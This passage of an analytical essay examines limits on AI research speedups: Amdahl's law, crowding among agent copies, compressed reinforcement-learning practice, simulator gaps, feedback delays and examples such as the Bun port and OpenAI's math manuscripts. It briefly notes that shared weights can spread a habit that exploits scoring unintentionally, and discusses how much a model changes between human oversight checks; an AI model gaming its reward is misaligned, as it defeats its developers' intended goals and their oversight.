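times as fast. Take a project that would keep one copy busy for 100 hours, five of them in steps that have to follow one another. Ten copies finish in 14.5 hours, a hundred copies in just under six, and a thousand in about five hours and six minutes. No number of copies can finish in less than five hours, so the project never goes more than 20 times as fast. Only faster copies would shorten those five hours.

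A task's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step must wait for the one before it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives cellular automata as an example. These are grids in which each cell's next state depends on the present state of its neighbours. For many of these grids, nobody knows how to find the thousandth state without working through the 999 before it.

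Amdahl's formula is optimistic because it leaves out the extra work of coordination. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) includes it, and gives the example of a code review in which agents can divide up 80% of the work but lose 20% of their efficiency to coordination. Eight agents then finish about three times as fast as one, and no number of agents could finish more than five times as fast. This calculation still treats the loss as constant. Under Brooks's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to teams of people and AI systems, communication grows with the square of the team's size. Ten workers form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. If every pair had to talk, adding workers would eventually slow the project down.

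A good reply to Amdahl, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* credits to John Gustafson, is that people with more processors often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. A company with a thousand copies can answer a thousand customers or search a thousand programs for bugs, and almost none of that work has to wait for the rest. Premise 2 is true for jobs like these, but it is harder to defend when the copies are all working on one project.

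### The parallelisation penalty

Economists who study research usually describe the loss from crowding with a power law, in which *N* workers produce *N*^λ times as much as one. There is no loss when λ is 1, and the loss grows as λ falls. When λ is 0.4, a thousand workers produce about 16 times as much as one. That is about the lowest value AI forecasters use, and it seems to come from studies of software engineering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for research across the whole economy, but says the exponent is hard to estimate.

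| Workers | Exponent 0.4 | Exponent 0.75 | Amdahl's law, 5% in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 32 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 178 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | 32,000 | 20 |

The columns differ most in the last row because Amdahl's law limits the total speedup and a power law doesn't. Beyond about 1,800 workers, even the lowest exponent gives a larger speedup than Amdahl's law allows for a task in which 5% of the steps must be done in sequence. An exponent estimated from teams of ordinary size may therefore be a poor guide to what a million copies would do.

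### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that standard models of research wrongly assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed, even with diminishing returns. His counterexample is raising the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

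A good simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, which would make a bigger team worth having. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology and counts them as a separate input to research. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers (with their equipment) or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results.

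He thinks this technology has usually kept up because the number of researchers grew slowly. Automation could change that. As an invented example, suppose the supply of AI researchers doubles every three months, while the number a project can use doubles every year. After two years there are 256 times as many researchers, but the project can use only four times as many, so most of the new researchers have nothing useful to do.

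Trammell gives two reasons why AI research in particular has a ceiling. First, its experiments have serial depth, because a training run consists partly of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but shortening any one experiment takes an advance such as faster chips. Second, the thinking needs coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

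Adding more chips would not let a developer try every possible version of a model at once, either. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. The equipment needed to store them would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

The ceiling matters most for an intelligence explosion in which AI researchers multiply their own number by improving the algorithms they run on. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

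- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the effective supply of researchers grows, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual forecasts stand.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, only later and more gradually.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

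He doesn't claim to know which case is real, and says that hardly anyone has studied the question. The model therefore gives no reason to expect slow progress. But it does show that we can't tell which case is real from past growth in research and its results, because the ceiling seldom had an effect in the past.

AI copies may also be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same weights and background information, so they don't need years of education or weeks of settling in, and they can exchange code and experimental records. Presumably they also won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when machines take over research. But a fast-growing population of copies could still reach the new limit.

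To measure this, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The period is fixed because research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and in a long study that slowdown would look much like crowding. Researchers could then see when extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point.

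### One long attempt or several short ones

A simpler experiment gives a model a fixed number of tokens and compares one long chain of reasoning with several shorter ones. The published results conflict. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on three sets of hard reasoning problems and found that chains that built on earlier attempts beat separate chains whose answers were put to a vote in 95.6% of comparisons. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with 16,000 tokens, parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain extended by telling the model to wait and think more.

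The two experiments probably produced conflicting results because they lengthened the reasoning in different ways. Revising an earlier attempt gives a model something to work on, while telling it to keep thinking can lead it away from a right answer. The kind of task also matters. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 on long series of steps. Voting among several quick answers at each turn helped only a little, much less than letting the model use the same number of tokens to reason before answering.

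Zarov and colleagues ran a fuller comparison with a model they had trained to work in teams. In the team version, one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, and they all share files and a message board. The first alternative was a single agent that couldn't hand in its answer until it had written as many tokens as the team. The second was eight agents that never communicated, with a ninth run of the model to choose among their answers. Four of the benchmarks show how the results varied:

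| Task | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight separate agents | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional assignments | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| Hard-to-find facts | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

Separate agents did best on tasks where one successful attempt was enough and the chooser could recognise it. The team did best on tasks that required dividing the work and fitting the parts together. Over all 14 benchmarks, the team beat the separate agents by less than a point on average. Where the team improved on a single ordinary agent, a single agent with extra tokens achieved about four fifths of the gain.

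The team's main advantage was that it needed only about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, for example 48 minutes instead of 132 for an olympiad proof. These times are calculated, assuming 50 tokens a second and no queueing for the hardware. A threefold speedup is modest for nine agents. If Amdahl's law applies, about a quarter of the work was sequential, and a team organised in the same way could never be more than four times as fast as the single agent, however many agents it had.

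These results also overstate the benefit of teams, because this model had practised working in one. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same set-up, each did worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks than alone, though this may be partly because the software was unfamiliar.

Separate attempts also require someone to pick the right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split success into the chance that at least one attempt is right and the chance of then choosing a right one. They took three candidate programs for each of 500 combinations of model and task, and compared two ways of choosing among them. When the model itself judged the candidates, 376 of the choices were correct. When the choice was the program that passed the most sample tests supplied with the task, 453 were correct. In some of their other tasks, agents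 worked in apps where actions have lasting effects, so nobody could discard a bad attempt and use another.

More attempts also help least on the hardest problems. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred independent tries. If it succeeds one time in a million, it needs a million tries for the same chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each new one often takes exponentially more computing.

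### From one agent to a thousand

The largest published test of team size comes from Microsoft Research. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild large existing programs from scratch without internet access. They used five of the hardest tasks available and scored each group by the share of tests its program passed. The average score was 19.3% for one agent, 20.7% for eight, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. On one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, the researchers tested up to 1,024 agents, and the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

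The last eightfold increase in agents raised the score by about four points. Scores like these may understate the gain in output, because the tests that remain are presumably harder. Comparing how long each group took to reach the same score is fairer. On pandoc, eight agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check and 128 agents by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.4. This is a very rough measurement, since it comes from one program with checks half an hour apart, and its close match with the forecasters' most pessimistic figure must be partly luck, but it is far below an exponent of 1.

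Some smaller experiments are closer to AI research itself. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three tasks out of four, by 21% on a programming-contest problem. The extra agents brought no gain on the fourth task, nanochat-autoresearch, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. That task is the most similar of the four to Trammell's proposal, although a single result with four agents is weak evidence about how thousands would perform.

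Such losses occur partly because agents can't share everything they know. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes a "coordination tax" that arises because each agent has to condense its view of the whole task into short messages to the others. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that larger groups of competent models generally got more done in total, but less per agent.

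Better organisation recovers some of the loss, as Trammell's model predicts. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) gave parallel research agents specialised roles and a shared record of their experience. The GPU programs these agents wrote ran with 1.9 to 27.5% less delay than those written by agents exploring independently. Zhan and colleagues removed the central manager from their groups because one agent can't direct a thousand. Their agents claimed tasks for themselves, and at the largest group size several took on merging other agents' work.

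No experiment has shown where the ceiling lies on what adding more copies can achieve, and some ways of analysing the data would hide it. For example, *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula for the performance of *N* research agents after a time *t*, and the formula approaches a perfect score as *N* grows, however short the time. The formula may work well within the range of the data, but extending it to a million agents and ten minutes requires the same assumption that Trammell rejects in the case of the robot factory.

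### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies of one model also share its faults. Trammell considers this a severe limitation at present. He writes that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Statistics gives a way to see how much this costs. Suppose that *N* copies each estimate some quantity and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *c*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of

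1 ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*)

independent estimates. This is Amdahl's formula again, with shared error in place of sequential work. At a correlation of 0.05, a million copies are worth no more than 20 independent judges. At 0.5 they are worth no more than two.

The same problem affects copies that check one another's work. In the teams that Zarov and colleagues trained, the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training. Every agent had the same weights, so they differed only in their instructions and in what they had read. Such a reviewer can catch a slip that another agent made because it was handling too much information, but it is much less likely to catch a misconception that comes from the weights. Ten independent reviewers that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in ten billion, while ten with identical blind spots would still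 miss one in ten.

Trammell expects the problem to shrink, because developers can change a neural network much more easily than a brain and could eventually build teams more varied than any human team. They could also mix models from different companies. Either way, the agents would share less of the starting point that makes copies easy to coordinate.

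## How training packs years of practice into days

Premise 3 is that AI systems can pack years of practice into much less wall-clock time, and that copies can share what they learn. Existing systems already do both. OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2, played the equivalent of about 40,000 years of the game in ten months and then beat the world champions. But people become champions after a few years of practice, so a year of play must have taught the program far less than it teaches a person.

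### One round of training

OpenAI Five learned by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt from start to finish is a training episode, such as a game of Go or a try at fixing a bug. A round of training has four steps:

1. Many copies with the same weights attempt the task, choosing their actions partly at random so that they don't all do the same thing.
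2. A program scores each attempt, for example by who won the game.
3. The training software calculates a gradient from each attempt. This is a list with one number per weight, which shows how to nudge that weight so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely.
4. The software averages the gradients, changes the weights by a small step and sends the new weights to every copy.

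In games, the system usually trains against another copy of itself or an earlier version. Researchers call this self-play, and its advantage is that the opponent improves as the system does.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training loop behind OpenAI Five. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. One group of machines ran the games, another chose the heroes' moves, and up to 1,536 GPUs calculated gradients. The system sent out new weights after every 32 updates, or about once a minute.

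A training game could take two hours to run, far longer than the minute between versions of the network. At first the machines sent in only finished games, and the gradients were often useless or harmful because the data came from weights thousands of updates old. So the team had the machines send in fragments of about 34 seconds of play, and used the network's own estimate of how the game was going in place of the final result. Even then, data only eight versions out of date slowed learning significantly.

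### Faster simulators and more of them

If *N* simulators run in parallel, each at *r* times the speed of the real activity and with its own copy of the system, they gather *N* × *r* days of practice in one day. When the copies share updates, each benefits from all of this practice rather than only its own *r* days.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, gained from both factors. It started with random moves and no human games to learn from. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), it played 4.9 million games in about three days, taking 0.4 seconds over each move. At 150 moves a game, each game took one minute, so about 1,100 games must have been running at any moment. If a serious game between people takes two hours, *r* was about 120, and AlphaGo Zero fitted about 1,100 years of play into the three days.

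OpenAI Five's games ran at half real speed (*r* = ½). Slowing them down let each machine run slightly more than twice as many, which increased the total amount of play. 40,000 years of play over 180 days of training is about 220 years a day, or 81,000 times real time. At half speed, this takes about 160,000 streams of play at once.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple, produced 42 years of driving an hour on one machine with eight GPUs, about 360,000 times faster than real time. It did this by running 38,400 small worlds in parallel, with up to 150 road users in each, and choosing actions for about 2.6 million road users at once. At 7.4 million choices a second, each road user acted every 0.35 seconds, and each action covered about 0.3 seconds of simulated time. Time in each world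 therefore ran slightly slower than real time, and slower still if we count the pauses for learning.

| System | Practice | Wall-clock training time | Practice per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million games | about 3 days | 1.6 million games |
| AlphaStar, first version | up to 200 years per agent | 14 days | up to 14 years |
| OpenAI Five | about 40,000 years | 180 days | about 220 years |
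| OpenAI's robot hand | about 13,000 years | several months | not given |
| Gigaflow | 9,500 years | under 10 days | about 1,000 years |

The figures for OpenAI Five and the robot hand come from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). The figures for the first version of DeepMind's StarCraft program come from *AlphaStar* (DeepMind, 2019).

The practice worked, at least on the tasks the systems had practised. AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after 36 hours, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). (*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) gives three days, which was the length of the whole run.) Silver reports in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier program 100 games to none. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public,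 though it could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. A single Gigaflow driver outscored the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks.

### Sharing weights and sharing words

Geoffrey Hinton has argued that copies of a neural network have an advantage over people, however fast they run, because they can share what they learn directly. The copies have identical weights, so if one copy's experience shows that a certain weight should go up a little, every other copy can make the same change. People can't do this, because a connection in one brain has no exact counterpart in another. A teacher has to put what she knows into words, and the student then has to practise until he has learned it.

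A person speaks about 160 words a minute. OpenAI Five had 159 million weights and sent out a new version about once a minute, so its copies received about a million numbers for every word a person could have said. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since most of those numbers had probably hardly changed in a minute, and a few words, such as "wash your hands", can sum up years of work. But a lot of skill is hard to put into words, and copying weights transfers that too.

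Copying weights only works between networks of the same design. When Akkaya and colleagues wanted to change the design of the network that controlled their robot hand, they had the new network practise the task while the training software pushed its choices towards those of the old one. This avoided losing weeks or months of training.

Shared weights can also spread bad habits. If a habit raises the score in most of the simulated games, every copy gets it in the next version, even if it exploits the scoring in a way nobody wanted.

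### A million copies learning for a day

Steinhardt, who credits Hinton with the argument, forecast that in 2030 the copies of a leading model could together learn from 2,500 human-equivalent years of experience a day. He reached this figure in two ways.

The first divides his 1.8 million years of work by a training run of at most 1.2 years, which gives 1.5 million copies working at once. He rounds this down to a million. In one day, a million copies do a million days of work, or about 2,700 years, which he also rounds down.

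The second starts from the number of users. In January 2023, about 13 million people used ChatGPT each day. Assuming a few minutes of text each, he put the daily total at 50,000 days of text. If use grew 20-fold, a model would produce a million days of text every day. In one hour it could process a million hours of conversation, or 114 years, which is more than anyone hears in a lifetime.

The first estimate looks too high if the same chips also have to do the learning. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computing as writing it, so doing both cuts the number of copies from 1.5 million to about 375,000, which together get about 1,000 years of practice a day. The second estimate depends on whether the conversations contain a usable score, which can be hard to infer because a user who closes the window may be satisfied or may have given up.

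Both estimates also assume that a model can make good use of so much experience at once. The gradient from one attempt is noisy, because a good move can lose a game and a bad one can win it. Averaging over more attempts removes the noise, but once little noise remains, further attempts add almost nothing to the update. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues worked out roughly where this happens. If *B* is the batch size, the amount of experience behind one update, the update achieves a fraction

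1 ÷ (1 + *B*c/*B*)

of the progress that a noise-free update would make. *B*c is the critical batch size. A batch of that size gets half of the possible progress, and a batch ten times as large gets 91%, so ten times the experience doesn't even double the progress.

Berner and colleagues measured the effect early in OpenAI Five's training. With batches of 123,000 time steps, the system needed 2.5 times as many versions to reach a given level of skill as it did with batches of 983,000, eight times the size. Putting these figures into the formula gives a critical batch size of about 270,000 steps and implies that no batch size would have been more than 3.2 times as fast as the smaller one. These are rough estimates from one stage of one project. Berner and colleagues suspected that large batches help more later in training, which makes sense because it takes more games to tell a good strategy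 from a slightly better one.

Steinhardt expected little waste, because developers routinely train on batches in the millions. A million copies working at human speed would soon exceed that, since they would write about 500 million tokens a minute. The developer could use these tokens for many small updates instead of one large one, but only if the attempts were short. If each attempt takes an hour, a million attempts finish at about the same time, and most may only confirm what a few thousand would have shown. More varied tasks would make better use of the copies, because each task has its own lessons.

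Many short attempts also can't teach everything that long experience does. If a million people each spent one day working in a hospital, together they would see almost every known disease, but none of them would see how a patient was doing six months after treatment. Training teaches more than a million separate first days would, because each round builds on what was learned in the last. OpenAI Five went through about 260,000 versions in sequence, each trained on about eight weeks of new play. That adds up to its 40,000 years of play, but it couldn't learn from them about anything that takes longer than a game.

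### How little a year of practice can teach

The objection to the opening comparison concerns sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per unit of experience. If a system needs thousands of years of play to match a person with a few thousand hours, describing its training in years makes it sound far more experienced than it is.

Suppose a professional Dota player has practised for 10,000 hours, or 1.1 years without a break. OpenAI Five used about 35,000 times as much practice. Some of this was wasted because the team kept changing the program during the project. The team then trained a second version with the final settings, which took a fifth of the computing and won over 98% of its games against the first. If practice shrank in proportion, the second version needed about 8,000 years, still 7,000 times as much as the professional.

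The speed argument, though, depends on how long the learning takes by the clock. The second version took two months. A person who practises eight hours a day needs nearly three and a half years to reach 10,000 hours, about 20 times as long. Measured in simulated years, the program practised almost 50,000 times faster than real time, but its poor sample efficiency reduced that advantage to a factor of about 20, which is still large. In Go the factor was over a thousand, because AlphaGo Zero needed three days for what takes the best players ten years or more.

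People also have a head start. A new Dota player already knows what a map is and that it's bad to run out of health, while OpenAI Five had to discover such things by trial and error. The second version of AlphaStar shows how much a head start can help. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate recorded human games, as they describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment, a version with all the help from human data reached a rating of 1,540, and one with none reached 149. At that gap, the weaker version would win about one game in 3,000.

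The gap in sample efficiency between programs and people hasn't closed. Gigaflow's 9,500 years of driving are over 500 times as long as a 17-year-old learner driver has been alive. Much of that driving was too routine to learn from, and the training software discarded up to 80% of the data as uninformative. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) still describes self-play as data-hungry, requiring billions of steps.

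Language models show a similar gap. The computing figures for GPT-3 imply that it trained on about 300 billion tokens. A person reading nonstop at 300 words a minute would need about 1,400 years to read that much text. Someone who reads four hours a day for 50 years would get through less than a hundredth of it, and most people learn to talk long before they can read. Training sets have grown since GPT-3 was released in 2020.

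Better methods can reduce the amount of practice or the computing needed for each game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a Go program that needed about 50 times less computing than comparable systems. It trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs and overtook one that had used thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Some of the improvements were specific to Go, but many were not. If researchers reduced the amount of practice needed by a similar factor without slowing the simulators, the wall-clock advantage over people would grow by the same factor.

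More games don't necessarily make a skill broader. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection that AlphaGo Zero couldn't cope with variations of Go without retraining. A good human player would play worse than usual on a board of an unusual size, but could still play.

### When practice is not like the real thing

Compressing practice also requires a simulator, and no simulator matches the world exactly. The clearest measurements come from the robot hand, which Akkaya and colleagues trained to solve a Rubik's cube with its fingers. Existing software worked out which faces to turn. Because the simulated hand and cube behaved somewhat differently from the real ones, they varied the simulation's physics, lighting and other features during training, hoping that the range would include real conditions. In most of their work, a program widened the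 range as the hand improved.

They compared methods on the easier task of turning a block to a series of target positions. The score is the average number of targets reached in a row, up to 50, over 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand.

| Variation during training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Range set by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic range, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
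| Automatic range, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

In simulation the first two methods looked about equally good, so a developer who tested them only there might have chosen the wrong one. The gap between simulation and reality was even larger for the vision network. When trained on unvaried images, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees in reality, too large an error to be useful. With varied images, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. These results are from 2019 and robots have improved since, but the reason for the gap is general. The world also changes after training. When the team retested an older block-turning program on the real hand, its score had dropped from 18.8 to 4.0, presumably because they had altered the equipment and the simulation in the meantime.

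Driving simulators are fast partly because they leave things out. Gigaflow gives each driver the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so the driver doesn't have to recognise them in a camera image. *CaRL* (2025) warns that a simplified simulator may be easier than the problem it represents, and recommends testing on the original. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their driver in other people's simulators, including on recorded traffic from real streets. In one set of 44,097 scenarios it had 187 collisions, and they judged that it could have avoided five of them. They also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but that figure, like all their test results, comes from simulation.

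*TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps, with vehicles that all obey the same dynamics. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with different software. The resulting drivers performed worse than Gigaflow's. This may be due more to the software than to the approach, but it shows that others can't yet reliably reproduce Gigaflow's results.

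A program that starts from nothing has to crash many times before it learns not to, so its early practice has to happen somewhere harmless, such as a simulator. This is true even though a million real cars driving day and night could accumulate 9,500 years of driving in three and a half days.

### Attempts that take hours

Developers now use the same loop to train language models as agents, on tasks such as writing a program that passes tests. These models have already learned much from human text, so they need far less trial and error to get started than AlphaGo Zero did. But each attempt can take a long time. Zarov and colleagues' team of agents needed 48 minutes for an olympiad proof, and a single agent needed 132 minutes.

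If the training software waits for every attempt to finish before starting the next round, it can complete 30 rounds a day with 48-minute attempts, 11 with 132-minute attempts, and four with a six-hour programming task. OpenAI Five's training software sent out 1,000 new versions of the model in about 17 hours, while 1,000 rounds of a six-hour task would take 250 days. Running more copies adds attempts to each round but doesn't shorten it.

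Developers can start new attempts before the slowest ones finish, but the model then learns from attempts made with outdated weights. OpenAI Five also learned from fragments of games, which is harder to do here. A Dota game shows progress all the time, through things like gold and hero deaths, but half a proof may give no sign of whether the rest will work. Faster chips shorten the rounds, but not the time spent running other programs. Practice is therefore hardest to compress on the tasks that most resemble a person's job.

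### What changes between two checks

People who supervise a training run usually check it from time to time, and a system can change a great deal between checks. If DeepMind's researchers had started AlphaGo Zero at six on a Friday evening and gone home, it would have played random moves at first, but by six on Sunday morning it would have been stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol. Its style also changed quickly. *Learning to Play* describes how it came to prefer a different sequence of corner moves after ten more hours of training.

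StarCraft took longer to learn, but a week of training still made a difference. AlphaStar beat the professional Dario Wünsch 5–0, trained for another week, and then beat Grzegorz Komincz, a stronger player of the in-game race it used, by the same score. Early in training, its agents favoured risky all-out attacks, but they later switched to building up their economy. Advice based on studying the early agents would have been out of date for the later ones.

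Progress isn't steady, so past checks are a poor guide to when the next one is needed. Vinyals and colleagues tested the second version of AlphaStar against people at three points. It started in the top 16% of players, reached the top 0.5% after 27 days and the top 0.15% after 44. OpenAI Five's developers tracked its skill automatically by having it play against a fixed set of opponents. Such a rating shows that a program is winning more often, but someone still has to watch the games to find out how.

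The number of years of practice a system gathers is a poor guide to how often people should check it. On one day of its training, OpenAI Five gathered about 220 years of play and went through some 1,440 versions. A million copies of a language model, each working on six-hour tasks, would gather about 2,700 years of practice in a day but complete only four rounds of learning. The language model would learn from far more experience in each round, yet people could test it after every round and still have hours to read the results.

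## Fast automatic tests and slow feedback from the world

Premise 4 is that AI systems can test and improve their own work quickly. This work is a cycle in which a person or program proposes a change, tests it, and uses the result to revise the proposal. Faster thinking shortens the proposing and revising, but usually not the feedback delay, which is the wall-clock time between trying something and learning whether it worked. When each attempt at a task takes hours, a system can complete only a few rounds of training a day, and the same limit applies to any work done by trial and error.

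### The slowest step sets the pace

Suppose an engineer needs nine hours to think of a change and one hour to test it, so that a cycle takes ten hours. A machine that thinks a hundred times as fast does its part in 5.4 minutes, but the test still takes an hour. The cycle now takes

9 ÷ 100 + 1 = 1.09 hours,

which is about nine times as fast as before. If the test takes a month, the same gain in thinking speed barely matters.

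| Length of the test | Cycle at human speed | Cycle with thinking 100 times as fast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9 hours 1 minute | 6.4 minutes | 85 times |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 1 hour 5 minutes | 9.2 times |
| 1 day | 33 hours | 24 hours 5 minutes | 1.4 times |
| 30 days | 30 days 9 hours | 30 days 5 minutes | 1.01 times |

Amdahl's law applies here too, with the test as the part that doesn't speed up. In the first row, thinking is still the slower step after the hundredfold speedup, so speeding it up further would help, but in the other rows that would make almost no difference.

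Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case near the top of the table. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crash. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks it would normally have taken two or three days. Each trial must have been short, because slow trials would have made the search take longer than two hours however fast Claude could think.

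### Two jobs that a computer could check

Anthropic also gives every new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, without a person having to judge anything. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code four times as fast.

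These figures measure how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude or a person works. Anthropic gives neither the time Claude took nor the speedup a person would reach in a week. It also warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it shouldn't be read as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is sounder, because they all started from the same code, and the best result improved about 17-fold in eleven months. But this task is close to an ideal case for premise 4, because the goal is a single number and a bad idea wastes only the time it takes to run.

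Translating Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust was a much larger job. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig kept producing crashes and memory leaks of a kind that Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program the machine can run, can often catch in advance. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it. With an early version of Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. That is about 33 times as fast in elapsed time. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the comparison, which depends on his estimate of a year.

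The port depended on Bun's good test suite, which is written in TypeScript, a third language, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, the suite contains about 60,000 tests, which make 1.39 million separate checks. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. About 64 copies worked at once at the peak, and together they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

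Writing this code took less time than getting it to work, even in a project chosen to suit fast machines. None of it worked at first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors, about 16,000 by Sumner's count, took another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to start and then to pass its tests. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Every test passed on Linux a day and a half later, and Windows took longer.

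The hardware also slowed the port. Sumner had to forbid the copies from running the compiler or any other slow command during translation, because they shared a machine and a single slow text search could block all disk reads and writes for minutes.

### Proofs that wait for a reader

A computer can quickly check a proof written in a language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Most proofs are written in ordinary prose, however, and a person has to read them, which is slower. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, some of the results had passed a computer check and others still needed a person to check them.

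An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data. It had been more careful with a smaller set of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, helping to put the proofs into Lean and taking responsibility for their correctness.

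If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had no Lean proof. Experts usually take months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If a referee needed only 100 hours for each, reviewing all 216 would take 21,600 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. The model's thinking for the same results, at three hours each, comes to 648 hours, which a developer with enough chips could run in parallel and finish in an afternoon.

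Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated the argument of one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are a small share of the 722, but they reflect only the mistakes that people have found, and most of the manuscripts have probably had few careful readers. Some are also hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

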